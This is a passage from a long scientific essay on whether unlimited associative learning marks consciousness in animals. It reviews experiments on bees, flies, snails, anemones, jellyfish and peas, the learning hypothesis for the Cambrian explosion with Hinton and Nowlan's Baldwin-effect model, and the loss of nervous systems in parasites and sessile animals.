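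Masking experiments could shorten the step from humans to animals. Birch and colleagues predict that masking a stimulus will prevent an animal from learning about it in the ways that make up UAL, while leaving simpler learning intact. Experimenters could test this with bees by flashing a coloured pattern and covering it with another. If the bees could learn only simple associations about the masked pattern, their brains would seem to treat seen and masked stimuli differently, much as human brains may. If they learned equally well in every way, either the mask would have failed on bees or their learning would not depend on the division that awareness seems to mark in people. LeDoux could still say that the bees had reported nothing, but he would have to explain why the same division appeared in such a different brain.

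## Which animals show open-ended learning

Birch and colleagues conjecture that UAL is present in most vertebrates, in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and in some arthropods, including honey bees and fruit flies. Rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish are capable of second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and learning about new compound stimuli, but separate experiments demonstrated each ability. In 2020, Birch and colleagues knew of no experiment that required an animal to combine all three, for instance by learning that one unfamiliar pattern predicts another after a delay.

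An older experiment on rats is one reason to want such tests. In 1975, the psychologists Peter Holland and Robert Rescorla taught rats that one signal predicted food and that a second signal predicted the first, which is called second-order conditioning. Then they made the food unattractive. The rats reacted less to the first signal, which showed that they could revise a value, but they reacted about as much as before to the second. An animal that passes a separate test for each ability may therefore be less flexible than those results suggest.

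### The features one at a time

Honey bees provide some of the best evidence that insects can learn about compound stimuli. A bee strapped into a small tube sticks out its tongue when sugar water touches its antennae. If an odour regularly comes before the sugar, the bee soon sticks out its tongue at the odour alone. Devaud, Papouin and colleagues used this response to test negative patterning in *Neural substrate for higher-order learning in an insect* (2015). They gave the bees sugar after each of two odours presented alone, but not after the two mixed together. The bees learned to respond more to the single odours than to the mixture, which they could not have done by adding the values of the two odours.

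The experimenters then injected a local anaesthetic into the mushroom bodies of some bees and gave control bees saline. The anaesthetised bees still learned to tell a rewarded odour from an unrewarded one, but they failed at negative patterning. This fits Birch and colleagues' prediction that some brain damage will impair UAL but spare limited learning. A stronger test would check whether the same bees also lost second-order and trace conditioning.

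In 2020, Durrieu and colleagues reported that fruit flies can solve negative patterning too, with electric shocks in place of sugar. The flies needed repeated training, and early on they seemed to treat the mixture as the sum of its parts.

Goldfish, bees and flies can all do second-order conditioning. Birch and colleagues based their case for insects on compound learning about sights and second-order conditioning with smells. They accepted that an insect might have a separate mechanism for each sense, neither of which would amount to UAL. This is less of a concern because the experiments on negative patterning show that bees and flies can also learn about compound smells.

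Smells are a poor choice for testing learning across a gap, however, because some of the odour may linger until the reward or punishment arrives. Pictures avoid this problem because they can be removed at once. In 2005, Shao-Wu Zhang and colleagues trained bees to fly past a pattern in a tunnel and then choose the match from two patterns. The bees could remember the first pattern for about five seconds. In 2022, Dhruv Grover and colleagues used visual signals for trace conditioning in fruit flies. As Zacks and Jablonka note, distractions disrupted this learning but not delay conditioning. A demanding second task had the same effect on people in Clark and Squire's experiments.

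Grover and colleagues traced the flies' visual learning to cells in the central complex, whereas bees need their mushroom bodies to learn about compound odours. If silencing either structure left the other ability intact, that would count against the prediction that the features of UAL share mechanisms.

Researchers often test flexible values by swapping the rewarded and unrewarded options and seeing whether an animal changes its choice. Bees, octopuses and cuttlefish can do this. In 2021, Alexandra Schnell and colleagues found that the cuttlefish that learned such a task fastest also waited longest for a food they preferred, in some cases for about two minutes. But an animal can pass this test by trial and error, because its old choice keeps failing. Making the reward unattractive is a better test, because the animal can then change its choice without trying the old one again.

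The case for open-ended learning is less complete for octopuses and cuttlefish than for bees. Birch and colleagues rely on the survey of animal learning in Ginsburg and Jablonka's book and cite no individual test of second-order or trace conditioning in cephalopods.

### Snails

Birch and colleagues conjecture that snails, segmented worms and roundworms lack UAL, though they say future experiments could easily prove them wrong. Snails are the most likely of the three to have it.

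The pond snail *Lymnaea stagnalis* can learn about an arbitrary chemical in one trial. In *A circuit mechanism linking past and future learning through shifts in perception*, experimenters paired one of two chemicals with sugar, and swapped the chemicals in a control experiment so that the result would not depend on which one they used. In 2006, Sugai and colleagues also showed second-order conditioning in pond snails with two simple stimuli, the appetising tastes of sugar and carrot juice. They paired one with an unpleasant taste until the snails avoided it, then used it to teach them to avoid the other.

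Nakai, Totani and colleagues (2020), in *Another Example of Conditioned Taste Aversion*, report that pond snails learn to avoid a taste even when the unpleasant stimulus comes much later, and they compare this to trace conditioning. The comparison may be too generous, because rats can learn to avoid a taste even if an experimenter makes them ill while they are under anaesthetic. This kind of learning may therefore not require an animal to keep the taste in mind. However, other experiments have found trace conditioning in land snails and slugs. Pond snails show less evidence of flexible values, since they keep avoiding a taste they have learned to avoid even after many harmless encounters with it.

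The remaining feature is learning about compounds. *Exploring the role of stress sensitivity in memory formation* (2026), by Rivi, Yakubets and colleagues, describes what they call configural learning in pond snails from a lake without crayfish, which prey on snails. They measured how fast 15 snails scraped at carrot juice with their mouthparts. The next day, they kept the snails for 45 minutes in carrot juice made with water from a crayfish tank, and three hours later they offered plain carrot juice again. The group as a whole did not seem to have learned, but some snails scraped at least 20 per cent more slowly than before, and the experimenters classed these as learners.

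Some snails would probably slow down that much by chance. The learners also had higher activity in several genes involved in stress and memory. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but stress might have reduced their appetite directly. Snails from other populations have learned the task on average, so there is little doubt that snails can learn it.

The task does not show that snails learn about a compound as a whole, though. A snail could pass by linking the taste of carrot with the smell of crayfish, which is ordinary association. To show compound learning, experimenters would need a test like negative patterning.

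On present evidence, snail learning is limited, because nobody has shown that snails can learn about compounds in this way or revise values quickly. But if separate successes are enough to credit bees with UAL, a few more experiments could justify crediting snails with it too. Snails also bear on whether the features of UAL cluster together. If second-order and trace conditioning turn out to be common in animals that cannot learn about compounds, the features cluster less tightly than Birch and colleagues expect.

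### Worms, jellyfish, sea anemones and peas

Salt normally attracts the roundworm *C. elegans*, but worms that have spent a few hours in salt without food avoid it. This is limited learning, because it changes the worm's response to a simple stimulus that already mattered to it.

Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher (2023), in *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis*, tested whether the starlet sea anemone, which has no brain, could learn to associate light with an electric shock. The shock makes the animal retract its tentacles. The main group received light and shock together 20 times in 50 minutes, while a comparison group received the same number of each at different times. Ten minutes later, the experimenters switched on the light alone, and an observer who did not know which group was which counted the animals that retracted their tentacles.

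| Group of 36 anemones | Retracted at the light |
|---|---|
| Before training | 19% |
| Light only | 11% |
| Shock only | 8% |
| Light and shock at different times | 30% |
| Light and shock together | 72% |

The comparison with the fourth group matters most, because repeated shocks can make an animal jumpy without teaching it anything about light. In a larger set of experiments, a computer measured the anemones' length from video and counted them as retracting only if they shrank by more than 10 per cent. Of those that had received light and shock together, 49 per cent retracted, compared with 24 per cent of the others. This method probably missed some subtle movements.

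This is good evidence that an animal without a brain can learn by association, but the anemones linked only one simple stimulus to a reflex. The light and shock also came together, so the anemones did not have to connect events separated in time.

The Caribbean box jellyfish, *Tripedalia cystophora*, has four small knobs, each with six eyes and about 1,000 nerve cells. It lives among mangrove roots, which can tear its thin skin, and it judges a root's distance by how dark the root looks against the water. In murky water, even a close root looks pale. Science News' *These brainless jellyfish use their eyes and bundles of nerves to learn* describes how Jan Bielecki and colleagues put 12 of these jellyfish in a round tank with pale grey stripes on the wall. At first the jellyfish swam into the wall as if the stripes were distant roots. Within about seven minutes, their collisions fell from 1.8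 to 0.78 a minute, and average distance from the wall rose from about 2.5 to 3.6 centimetres.

The experimenters also cut off some of the knobs, showed them pale bars, and gave them weak electrical pulses to imitate a collision. The isolated knobs began to send the signals that normally make a jellyfish turn away. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs wanted more animals tested before accepting that jellyfish learn, because there were only 12 and their performance varied a lot. The knob experiment makes learning more plausible, because a whole jellyfish might swim differently just from getting used to a tank, and an isolated knob cannot swim.

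*Associative learning* (2023), a commentary on Bielecki's experiment, says that nobody had previously shown convincingly that cnidarians can learn from the results of their own actions. But this learning is limited. As *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation* explains, the jellyfish already turns away from obstacles by tightening its bell unevenly. In the experiment, it learned to do this at a lower contrast. Nobody has shown that it can learn to avoid an arbitrary pattern or use one pattern to predict another.

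Ginsburg and Jablonka's original criterion for consciousness would have included these anemones and jellyfish, but their later ones do not.

In 2016, Monica Gagliano and colleagues claimed that even pea plants can learn by association. They grew seedlings in Y-shaped mazes for three days, using a fan to signal which arm the light would come from. The light came from the same arm as the wind for some seedlings and from the opposite arm for others. When the fan then blew without light, about two thirds of the seedlings grew towards the arm where the light would have been. The fan did not affect the growth of untrained seedlings.

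Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more plants, and whoever judged the direction of growth did not know how each plant had been trained. The fan had no such effect. Gagliano and colleagues replied that Markel's procedure was not suitable for testing associative learning. But his experiment was larger and better controlled than the original, so there is little reason to believe that peas learn this way. If they did, their learning would still be limited, because they would have linked one cue to a direction in which they already tend to grow.

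### A workspace in early fish

Fish have no neocortex, so Zacks and Jablonka have to explain how the counterpart of the hippocampus could have served early jawed fish as both a memory store and a global workspace.

A fish might smell food near a rock where a pike once attacked it. Visual signals from the rock go to the tectum and then through a relay to the forebrain, while the smell signals go straight to the forebrain. Both reach the fish's counterpart of the hippocampus, along with signals about hunger and danger. The cells there have many connections to one another, so seeing the rock can reactivate the rest of the activity pattern from the attack, including the part that represents the pike. Most of the cells are inactive at any moment, which may allow one pattern to dominate. The result can affect what the fish does, because most information from the upper forebrain has to pass through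 this region to influence behaviour.

Zacks and Jablonka think the two functions separated later in mammals and birds. In mammals, the neocortex became the workspace and the hippocampus specialised in memory. An animal could then bring a memory into the workspace without an external cue, and so have a distinct experience of remembering. This would also explain why people with hippocampal damage are still conscious. The same damage should be much more serious in a fish.

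Goldfish need their counterpart of the hippocampus to link events separated by a gap in time. That fits the proposal, but it would also be true if the region only stored memories. As a better test, Zacks and Jablonka suggest cutting the connections from the tectum to this region while leaving both connected to the systems for movement. They expect the fish to lose complex learning but keep simple learning. They also expect fish to show the sudden, widespread burst of brain activity that accompanies conscious perception in people, but they knew of no attempt to look for it.

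Their proposal complicates the idea that the features of UAL always go together. Smell signals do not pass through the tectum, so damage there might abolish complex learning about sights and sounds but not about smells.

Feinberg and Mallatt, by contrast, place most of a fish's experience in the tectum itself. Looking for the counterpart of a mammalian structure is also risky. Mikhalevich points out that biologists long underestimated birds partly because bird brains lack a mammal-like cortex. The behaviour of crows and parrots helped persuade them to look instead for areas that do similar work. Zacks and Jablonka also acknowledge that very little is known about complex learning in some fish, including sharks and rays, whose ancestors branched off earliest among the jawed vertebrates. The claim that all vertebrates have UAL therefore rests partly on the similarity of their brains.

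### Which animals each theory counts as conscious

The table compares the UAL theory with Feinberg and Mallatt's theory of sensory maps, Solms's theory of felt need, the action theories of Merker and of Klein and Barron, and Humphrey's theory of the self. "Open" means that the theory, as its supporters have stated it, does not settle the question.

| Animal | UAL | Sensory maps | Felt need | Action | Self and others |
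|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and parrots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goldfish | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Honey bees | Yes | Yes | Open | Yes | No |
| Octopuses | Yes | Yes | Open | Open | No |
| Pond snails | Open | Probably not | Open | Open | No |
| Roundworms | Open | No | Open | No | No |
| Jellyfish | Open | No | Open | No | No |

The theories disagree most about honey bees and octopuses. Better experiments on learning would not settle this, because Humphrey already accepts that both animals are clever and denies that cleverness requires experience. He is the only one of these theorists who denies that goldfish have experiences, though LeDoux also doubts that behaviour like theirs is evidence of feeling.

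Birch and colleagues' theory and Feinberg and Mallatt's agree about every animal known to have unlimited associative learning (UAL), but they could disagree about pond snails. If snails turned out to have all five features of UAL, Birch and colleagues would have to count them as conscious. Feinberg and Mallatt would have to either find detailed sensory maps in the snail's small nervous system or deny that UAL is enough for consciousness.

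## Whether learning drove the Cambrian explosion

Birch and colleagues date the first UAL to the Cambrian because vertebrates and arthropods already existed then. Ginsburg and Jablonka also make the bolder claim that learning helped cause the Cambrian explosion. Birch and colleagues describe this claim as logically independent of the theory's core, so UAL could have arisen in the Cambrian without having much effect on other animals.

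The bolder claim has varied in strength. In 2007 Ginsburg and Jablonka wrote that basic consciousness may have fuelled the explosion. Birch, reviewing their 2019 book, took them to mean that consciousness was its driving force. By 2025 Jablonka and Ginsburg described associative learning, and UAL in particular, as one of the factors. This weaker version is more plausible, since the explosion probably had several causes, but it is harder to refute.

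### From a learned habit to an arms race

Suppose an animal on the Cambrian seabed learns that a certain smell in the mud leads to worms. It can start digging for worms the same day, whereas a species that cannot learn would have to wait for a suitable mutation. Its offspring can learn the same habit if they live in the same place. Worms that burrow deeper or have tougher skins now leave more offspring, which in turn favors diggers with stronger limbs. Rivals that fed on the same worms have to find other food.

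Ginsburg and Jablonka think changes like these happened in many species at once. Learning let animals use new resources and move into new niches. It also made them better at hunting, escaping and choosing mates, and the species around them had to adapt or die out. Over many generations, the learned habits became partly inborn.

The digger needs only limited associative learning, and Birch and colleagues credit both limited and unlimited learning with driving the explosion. But Ginsburg and Jablonka no longer think limited learning requires consciousness. Learning could therefore have started the explosion when no animal was conscious.

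### Mental selection

Jablonka and Ginsburg argue that consciousness had its own effect on evolution through mental selection, in which animals shape other species by choosing according to what they perceive and feel. One of their examples is the giant prickly stick insect. Its young resemble the ants in whose nests they hatch, and the adults resemble crumpled leaves. Such detailed resemblance could evolve only if ants and predators noticed many features and attacked the insects with the worst disguises.

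Mate choice can have similar effects. A male peacock spider courts by raising two brightly coloured flaps, waving a pair of legs and vibrating, and a female who rejects his display may eat him. Mate choice can also shape species that have no minds. Some orchids look and smell like female bees because male bees pollinate the most convincing flowers.

The animals doing the choosing probably do not have to feel anything. If a bird eats the insects that look least like leaves, the same insects will survive whether or not the bird has experiences. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that telling such complex patterns apart requires UAL, and that UAL entails consciousness. The second claim comes from their theory, so elaborate disguises are not independent evidence for that theory.

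Even the first step is open to question, because a predator could select for insects that match leaves in colour, shape and movement without representing the combination as a whole. It could score each feature separately, add the scores, and attack if the total was too unlike a leaf. Better evidence of learning comes from fish and birds in which inexperienced females copy the mate choices of experienced ones, because a female has to remember what the chosen male looked like. These examples illustrate what discerning animals can do to other species, but none dates from the Cambrian, when animals may have been much less discerning.

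### Hinton and Nowlan's model

Offspring do not inherit what their parents learned, but in 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested that learning could still speed up genetic change indirectly. If an animal can learn the missing parts of a useful behaviour, it benefits from having genes for the other parts. According to Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, this partial set of genes would be useless without learning.

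Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) tested the idea with a computer model. Each of 1,000 simulated organisms has 20 genes, each controlling one connection in a small neural network. A gene can set its connection correctly, set it wrongly, or leave it to be learned. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible networks is useful, and a network with 19 correct connections is no better than one with none.

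An organism has up to 1,000 trials, in each of which it sets its learnable connections at random. It stops if it hits on the right combination. Its fitness, which determines its chance of mating, is

F = 1 + 19n/1000

where n is the number of trials left over. Fitness is 20 for an organism born with the whole network correct and 1 for one that never finds it. An organism with even one wrong gene can never succeed.

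Take an organism with ten correct genes and ten left to learning. Each trial has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so the organism has about a 62 per cent chance of succeeding within 1,000 trials. If it succeeds on the 400th, it has 600 left over and its fitness is 1 + 19 × 600/1000 = 12.4. Without learning, its ten correct genes would have been worthless. Averaging over good and bad luck gives these values for organisms with no wrong genes:

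| Genes left to learning | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 20 |

Learning turns a single spike of fitness into a slope that selection can climb. At the start, a quarter of the genes are correct, a quarter are wrong and half are left to learning, so only about three of the first thousand organisms have no wrong genes. But their descendants soon take over. Turney's *How to Shift Bias* reports an average fitness of about 11.6 after 50 generations, compared with about 1 without learning.

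Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem in their simulation. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, pointed out that the simulation showed only that selection favours the ability to learn, since many genes were still left to learning at the end. They ran the model until all the organisms were genetically identical. With learning, the fully correct set of genes took over in about 17 per cent of runs. They estimated that without learning it would take over in only about one run in ten million.

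Most of this difference comes from the starting point. In the version without learning, the half of the genes that had been left to learning did nothing useful, so only a quarter of the genes were correct. In *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) had already tried a fairer comparison, in which organisms that could not learn started with half their genes correct and half wrong. The correct set took over in 14 of 100 runs, each time within 150 generations. With learning, the correct set took about 2,000 generations on average in the runs where it took over.

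The model therefore gives little reason to think that learning makes the right genes take over sooner. It does suggest that a population that can learn will quickly adopt the useful behaviour, long before that behaviour is inborn. This may be enough for Ginsburg and Jablonka's argument, because a predator that has learned to dig is as dangerous to worms as one born knowing how.

The model fits the Cambrian poorly in other respects. The correct network stays the same for thousands of generations, whereas in an arms race the best way to catch prey changes as the prey evolve. Hinton and Nowlan accept that unpredictable surroundings are a good reason to learn, but they distinguish this from the Baldwin effect, which concerns stable conditions. The simulated organisms also guess at random and need only recognise success, so the model offers no reason to prefer unlimited learning to a much simpler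 kind.

### When learning slows evolution

The table also shows how learning can slow evolution. An organism with five genes left to learning is almost as fit as one with none, so selection does little to make the last five connections inborn. *Model of Interaction between Learning and Evolution* (2014) calls this the hiding effect and credits Mayley with demonstrating it in 1997. In *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, Keesing and Stork (1990) found that their simulated networks evolved fastest with an intermediate amount of learning, and slowly with none or a lot.

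Learning can also hinder evolution when evolution would have managed well without it. Fontanari and Santos found that if nearly half the genes were already correct and few were left to learning, learning made the correct set less likely to take over. And if each correct gene had been slightly useful by itself, selection could have built up the set gradually without learning. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that Baldwin's effect is of little interest to biologists who think most real problems can be solved gradually in this way.

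The flexibility that UAL gives an animal might therefore make it evolve more slowly than its prey or competitors. This is compatible with Ginsburg and Jablonka's claim, which is partly about the pressure that learners put on other species. But it means learning need not have sped up the learners' own evolution.

### Fossil brains and the order of events

Birch and colleagues say that well-preserved fossil brains of arthropods and vertebrates have the kind of structure UAL requires, and conclude that UAL evolved in both groups by the middle of the Cambrian. Palaeontologists disagree about how far to trust such fossils. In 2012 Xiaoya Ma and colleagues described dark traces in the head of *Fuxianhuia*, an arthropod that lived in what is now China about 520 million years ago, as a brain much like that of some living arthropods. Nerve tissue usually rots quickly, and in 2018 Jianni Liu and colleagues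 argued that traces like these could be films of microbes that grew on the decaying animal. Defenders of the brain interpretation reply that several specimens have traces of the same shape in the same place, which would be surprising if microbes had spread at random.

Even a perfectly preserved brain would be only indirect evidence of learning. Any large areas for combining the senses could have served to steer the animal, as Merker's theory would suggest.

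The order of events is a bigger problem for the claim that UAL drove the explosion. In *An increase in animal diversity was facilitated by ecologically-driven brain complexity*, Chipman describes the explosion as a cascade of changes. By about 550 million years ago, worm-like animals were grazing on mats of bacteria on the sea floor. About 539 million years ago, animals began to burrow into the mud, which eventually destroyed the mats. Shells, spines and claws then became more common, probably because of an arms race between predators and prey. Early members of most of today's major animal groups had probably appeared by about 530 million years ago, and trilobites, which were armoured arthropods, by 521 million.

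If UAL arose only in the middle of the Cambrian, it came too late to start the explosion. It could still have contributed to later changes, and simpler learning could have contributed to earlier ones. Jablonka and Ginsburg place the evolution of UAL during and after the early Cambrian, which allows for an earlier start, but the fossils do not show that UAL was present before the arms race began.

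Vertebrates are also an awkward case because, if they had UAL in the Cambrian, it had little visible effect on their diversity for a long time. Chipman dates their main increase in complexity and diversity to the next period, the Ordovician, and thinks their heavily mineralised skeletons make it hard to isolate the causes. Segmented worms became complex and diverse although Birch and colleagues conjecture that they lack UAL. Roundworms may now have more species than any other major group, despite their simple bodies and limited learning. UAL therefore seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to diversify, though other animals that could learn may have forced some of these worms to adapt.

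### Two origins or three

Birch and colleagues think the distribution of UAL suggests that it evolved three times, in vertebrates, arthropods and coleoids (the group of cephalopods that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish). Jablonka and Ginsburg also allow that it may have evolved only twice, with vertebrates and arthropods inheriting it from a common ancestor.

The second possibility does not fit well with their Cambrian date, because that ancestor lived before the Cambrian and UAL would have to be older than the explosion. It was also an ancestor of the molluscs, so snails would have lost UAL, if they do lack it, and coleoids would have evolved it again. Chipman sees no reason to think that this ancestor was much more complex than the other worms of its time. Three origins are therefore more likely, unless UAL is much more widespread than current evidence suggests.

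Coleoids appear in the fossil record about 250 million years after the Cambrian animals. Jablonka and Ginsburg attribute coleoid evolution to strong pressure from predatory fish. If they are right, an arms race produced open-ended learners in at least one case. The same may have happened in the Cambrian, and learning could then have intensified an arms race that it did not start.

### Oxygen, predators, eyes and genes

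Chipman thinks most proposed causes probably explain part of the explosion. Some of them would have made learning possible, so they are compatible with the idea that learning drove the explosion. A rise in oxygen, for example, could have let animals chase prey more and support larger brains, both of which take a lot of energy. Complex bodies and brains also required developmental genes, which control how an embryo forms its parts. But the worms of 550 million years ago probably already had many of the important ones, including the *Hox* genes that help lay out the body from front to back. Having these genes was therefore not enough to set off the explosion.

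The zoologist Andrew Parker proposed that the evolution of eyes triggered the Cambrian explosion, because animals suddenly had to survive among predators that could see them. Eyes could have had this effect without any learning, but they would also have made learning more useful by giving animals many more patterns to learn about. Predation is a more direct rival to learning as an explanation. A predator that attacks anything that moves will select for thick shells in its prey even if it never learns, and we cannot tell from a fossil shell whether the animals that attacked it could learn.

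Chipman's own proposal, the brain-first hypothesis, gives the nervous system a different central role. As predators multiplied and animals occupied more levels of the sea and the sea floor, they had more signals to process. Selection favoured brains with more specialised regions, and building them required more elaborate control of genes. These controls were then reused to build more varied limbs, guts and other organs. He thinks this happened separately in arthropods, molluscs and segmented worms.

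In this account, complex brains helped to produce complex bodies through shared genetic machinery rather than through learning. Chipman suggests testing this by comparing the genes of living animals. The gene networks that build the brain should contain the most regulatory elements, and other organs should use only some of them, with a different selection in each group. If he is right, the presence of complex brains in the groups that became most diverse would be weaker evidence for the learning hypothesis, because the shared genetic machinery could also explain it.

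### What could be tested

Birch and colleagues say the idea that associative learning drove the explosion is "not itself experimentally testable", so they propose testing some of its side effects. Besides their prediction about the genes for forgetting, they expect the gene networks behind learning and the stress response to have evolved together. They also predict that animals with only simple learning, such as flatworms and roundworms, pass on the effects of stress to their offspring more often than animals with UAL do, because the false alarms that come with UAL would make inherited stress more harmful.

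If these predictions are correct, they will support the idea that learning had disadvantages and that selection reduced them. But the predictions would be just as likely to hold if learning had evolved in the Cambrian as a result of the explosion, so they cannot show that learning was a cause of it.

Fossils may be more informative about causes. If palaeontologists found brains suited to complex learning in animals from before the spread of shells and spines, learning would at least have come early enough to help start the arms race. If such brains consistently appear only after predators had become common, open-ended learning would more likely be a product of the explosion that later added to it.

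## Lineages that lost brains and the costs of learning

If learning evolved because it helped animals hunt, escape and choose, animals that stopped doing these things should have lost some of their ability to learn, provided that learning has disadvantages. Many lineages have stopped. Some settle in one place and filter food from the water, and others live inside a host that feeds them. Several of these lineages have lost most of their nervous systems, an example of what biologists call regressive evolution, the loss of a complex trait.

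### The sea squirt does not eat its brain

Sea squirts are tunicates, the closest living relatives of the vertebrates. A sea squirt starts life as a swimming tadpole, then attaches to a rock and filters water for the rest of its life. Dennett and others have joked that the settled animal eats its brain because it no longer needs one.

The tadpole larva of the sea squirt *Ciona* cannot feed until it has settled. Most of its neurons die during metamorphosis, and the animal builds a new nervous system, mainly from undifferentiated cells that the larva held in reserve (Gigante, Piekarz and colleagues, 2024, *Specification and survival of post-metamorphic branchiomeric neurons in a non-vertebrate chordate*).

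A few larval neurons seem to survive. Gigante and colleagues made some neurons in the larva's "neck", just behind its brain, produce a glowing protein, which they turned from green to red with ultraviolet light. After metamorphosis, they found red cells in the young adult's brain. These cells probably become the neurons that control the beating hairs of the gill slits. Adults lose the larva's photoreceptors, but according to *Transcription Factors of the bHLH Family Delineate Vertebrate Landmarks* they still respond to changes in light by contracting their siphons and releasing eggs and sperm.

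The larva has only a small brain to lose. *Proteome analysis refines molecular processes underlying metamorphosis in the ascidian Ciona intestinalis* reports that it has fewer than 100 neurons. *Women in tunicate research* reports about 335 cells in its nervous system, of which about 68 per cent are not neurons, leaving roughly 107 neurons. A wiring diagram that Kerrianne Ryan and colleagues published in 2016 includes 177 neurons.

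The sea squirt therefore replaces one small nervous system with another that suits a filter feeder. This happens within a single life, so it does not show that the lineage lost anything in evolution. The ancestors of tunicates probably swam as adults, as amphioxus and some living tunicates do. But amphioxus has a simple brain too, so those ancestors may never have had open-ended learning.

### Barnacles, clams and microscopic parasites

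Barnacles are crustaceans, like crabs and shrimps, so their ancestors almost certainly had more elaborate brains and senses than they do. In its last stage, a barnacle larva has compound eyes and walks over rocks on its antennae, testing the surface before it cements its head down. The adult loses the compound eyes but keeps a few simple light receptors, which let it detect a passing shadow and pull its feathery legs into its shell. It also keeps a small brain and a larger cluster of nerve cells, or ganglion, that controls the legs.

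*Sacculina*, a barnacle that lives on crabs, has lost far more. The female larva settles on a crab and injects a few cells, which grow into a network of roots throughout the crab's body. A sac of eggs later emerges under the crab's abdomen. The adult has no limbs, gut or eyes, and little nervous system beyond a ganglion in the sac. It looks so unlike a barnacle that zoologists had to identify it from its larvae. The crab cleans and guards the sac as if it held the crab's own eggs, so the parasite benefits from its host's brain.

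Clams, mussels and other bivalves have no head. Instead of a single brain, most have three pairs of ganglia, one near the mouth, one in the foot and one beside the muscle that closes the back of the shell. Most other molluscs, including snails and octopuses, have a head, so the ancestors of bivalves probably had one too. It is less certain that those ancestors had much of a brain, because chitons, a group of armoured molluscs, have a head but mostly simple nerve cords.

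*Intoshia variabili*, which lives inside a flatworm and leaves it only to reproduce, may have the most reduced nervous system on record. The free-swimming male is about 0.035 millimetres long and the female about 0.08. In *Extreme Genome and Nervous System Streamlining in the Invertebrate Parasite Intoshia variabili* (2020), Slyusarev, Starunov and colleagues stained the animals for serotonin, a chemical many neurons use to signal, and counted their cell nuclei. They found about two nerve cells in the male and four in the female, which also has a three-celled sense organ. *Intoshia* has no gut, but the male has 16 muscle cells and the female 32. Slyusarev and colleagues think these muscles serve mainly for mating and releasing young, since the animals swim with tiny beating hairs.

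*Intoshia* is an orthonectid, a kind of parasite. Genetic evidence places orthonectids among the annelids, or segmented worms, and *Rare Evolutionary Events Support the Phylogenetic Placement of Orthonectida Within Annelida* adds support from their mitochondrial genomes. Earthworms, which are also annelids, have a brain and a ganglion in each segment. *I. variabili* has only 5,120 protein-coding genes and has lost about half of the known genes for growing and connecting neurons. This loss is good evidence that its ancestors had a larger nervous system. Parasitism may not be the only reason for the loss, because *I. linei*, a larger parasitic relative, has six nerve cells.

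Other parasites have lost their neurons altogether. Dicyemids live in the kidneys of octopuses and squid, and adults have only about 30 cells (Lu, Kanda and colleagues, 2019, *Dicyemid Mesozoans*). Their genes place them in the same broad group of animals as flatworms, molluscs and annelids, which have nervous systems. *Dicyemida and Orthonectida* reports that dicyemids seem to have lost many genes for nerves and muscles. Myxozoans, which infect fish and worms, also have no nervous system. Genetic evidence shows that they are cnidarians, like jellyfish, although biologists once classed them as single-celled organisms. Myxozoans still have a version of the jellyfish's stinging capsule, which they use to attach to a host.

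| Animal | What remains of its nervous system | Do Birch and colleagues credit its relatives with UAL? |
|---|---|---|
| Adult sea squirt | A ganglion, rebuilt at metamorphosis | Yes, most vertebrates |
| Adult barnacle | A small brain, a large ganglion, simple light receptors | Yes, some arthropods |
| *Sacculina* | Little more than one ganglion | Yes, some arthropods |
| Bivalves | Usually three pairs of ganglia | Only octopuses, squid and cuttlefish |
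| *Intoshia variabili* | Two to four nerve cells | No |
| Dicyemids | None | Only octopuses, squid and cuttlefish |
| Myxozoans | None | No |

These cases show that a lineage can lose almost all of its nervous system. They are much weaker evidence that a lineage can lose UAL, because most of these lineages probably never had it. For example, Birch and colleagues conjecture that annelids lack UAL, so *Intoshia* may have lost only simple learning. Barnacles and *Sacculina* are the best candidates for having lost UAL, but only if early crustaceans had it.

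### Parasites and settlers that kept more

Many parasites have good brains. Lampreys suck the blood of other fish, but they keep their image-forming eyes and mapped senses. Female cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests and have to remember where the nests are. In 1993, David Sherry and colleagues found that female brown-headed cowbirds had a larger hippocampus than males, which do not search for nests. Parasitic wasps learn which smells lead to the insects in which they lay their eggs.

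The wasp *Megaphragma* is about 0.2 millimetres long. In 2012 the entomologist Alexey Polilov estimated that it had 7,400 neurons, nearly all of which lose their nuclei before the wasp becomes an adult. A female *Intoshia* is less than half as long and has only four neurons. Its size limits how many it could have, but the number is probably this low because the animal has little to do.

Some animals that move little have surprisingly good eyes. A scallop can swim short distances by clapping its shell, and it may have 200 eyes around the shell's edge, each with a mirror that focuses an image. Ark clams and tube-dwelling fan worms hardly move but have many small compound eyes. The biologist Dan-Eric Nilsson compared these eyes to burglar alarms, because they detect an approaching predator and trigger a withdrawal. Scallops and ark clams evolved their eyes after their ancestors lost their heads.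 An animal can therefore evolve better eyes without a large brain, if it needs the eyes only for a few reactions.

The number of decisions an animal still has to make is therefore a better guide to how much of a brain it will keep than whether it is a parasite or stays in one place, which are poor guides. A lamprey has to find another fish when it leaves its victim, while an adult *Sacculina* never leaves its crab.

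### What learning costs a fruit fly

If keeping the ability to learn had no disadvantage, animals with fewer decisions to make would not need to lose it. The best evidence of a disadvantage comes from fruit flies. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, bred flies for 51 generations in conditions that favored learning. The flies could lay eggs on either of two fruit jellies, one of which contained bitter quinine. Later they chose again between the same two jellies without quinine, and the experimenters kept only the eggs from the jelly that had not been bitter. The experimenters varied which jelly was bitter between generations, so an inborn preference would not have helped. The flies became better at learning and remembering which jelly to avoid.

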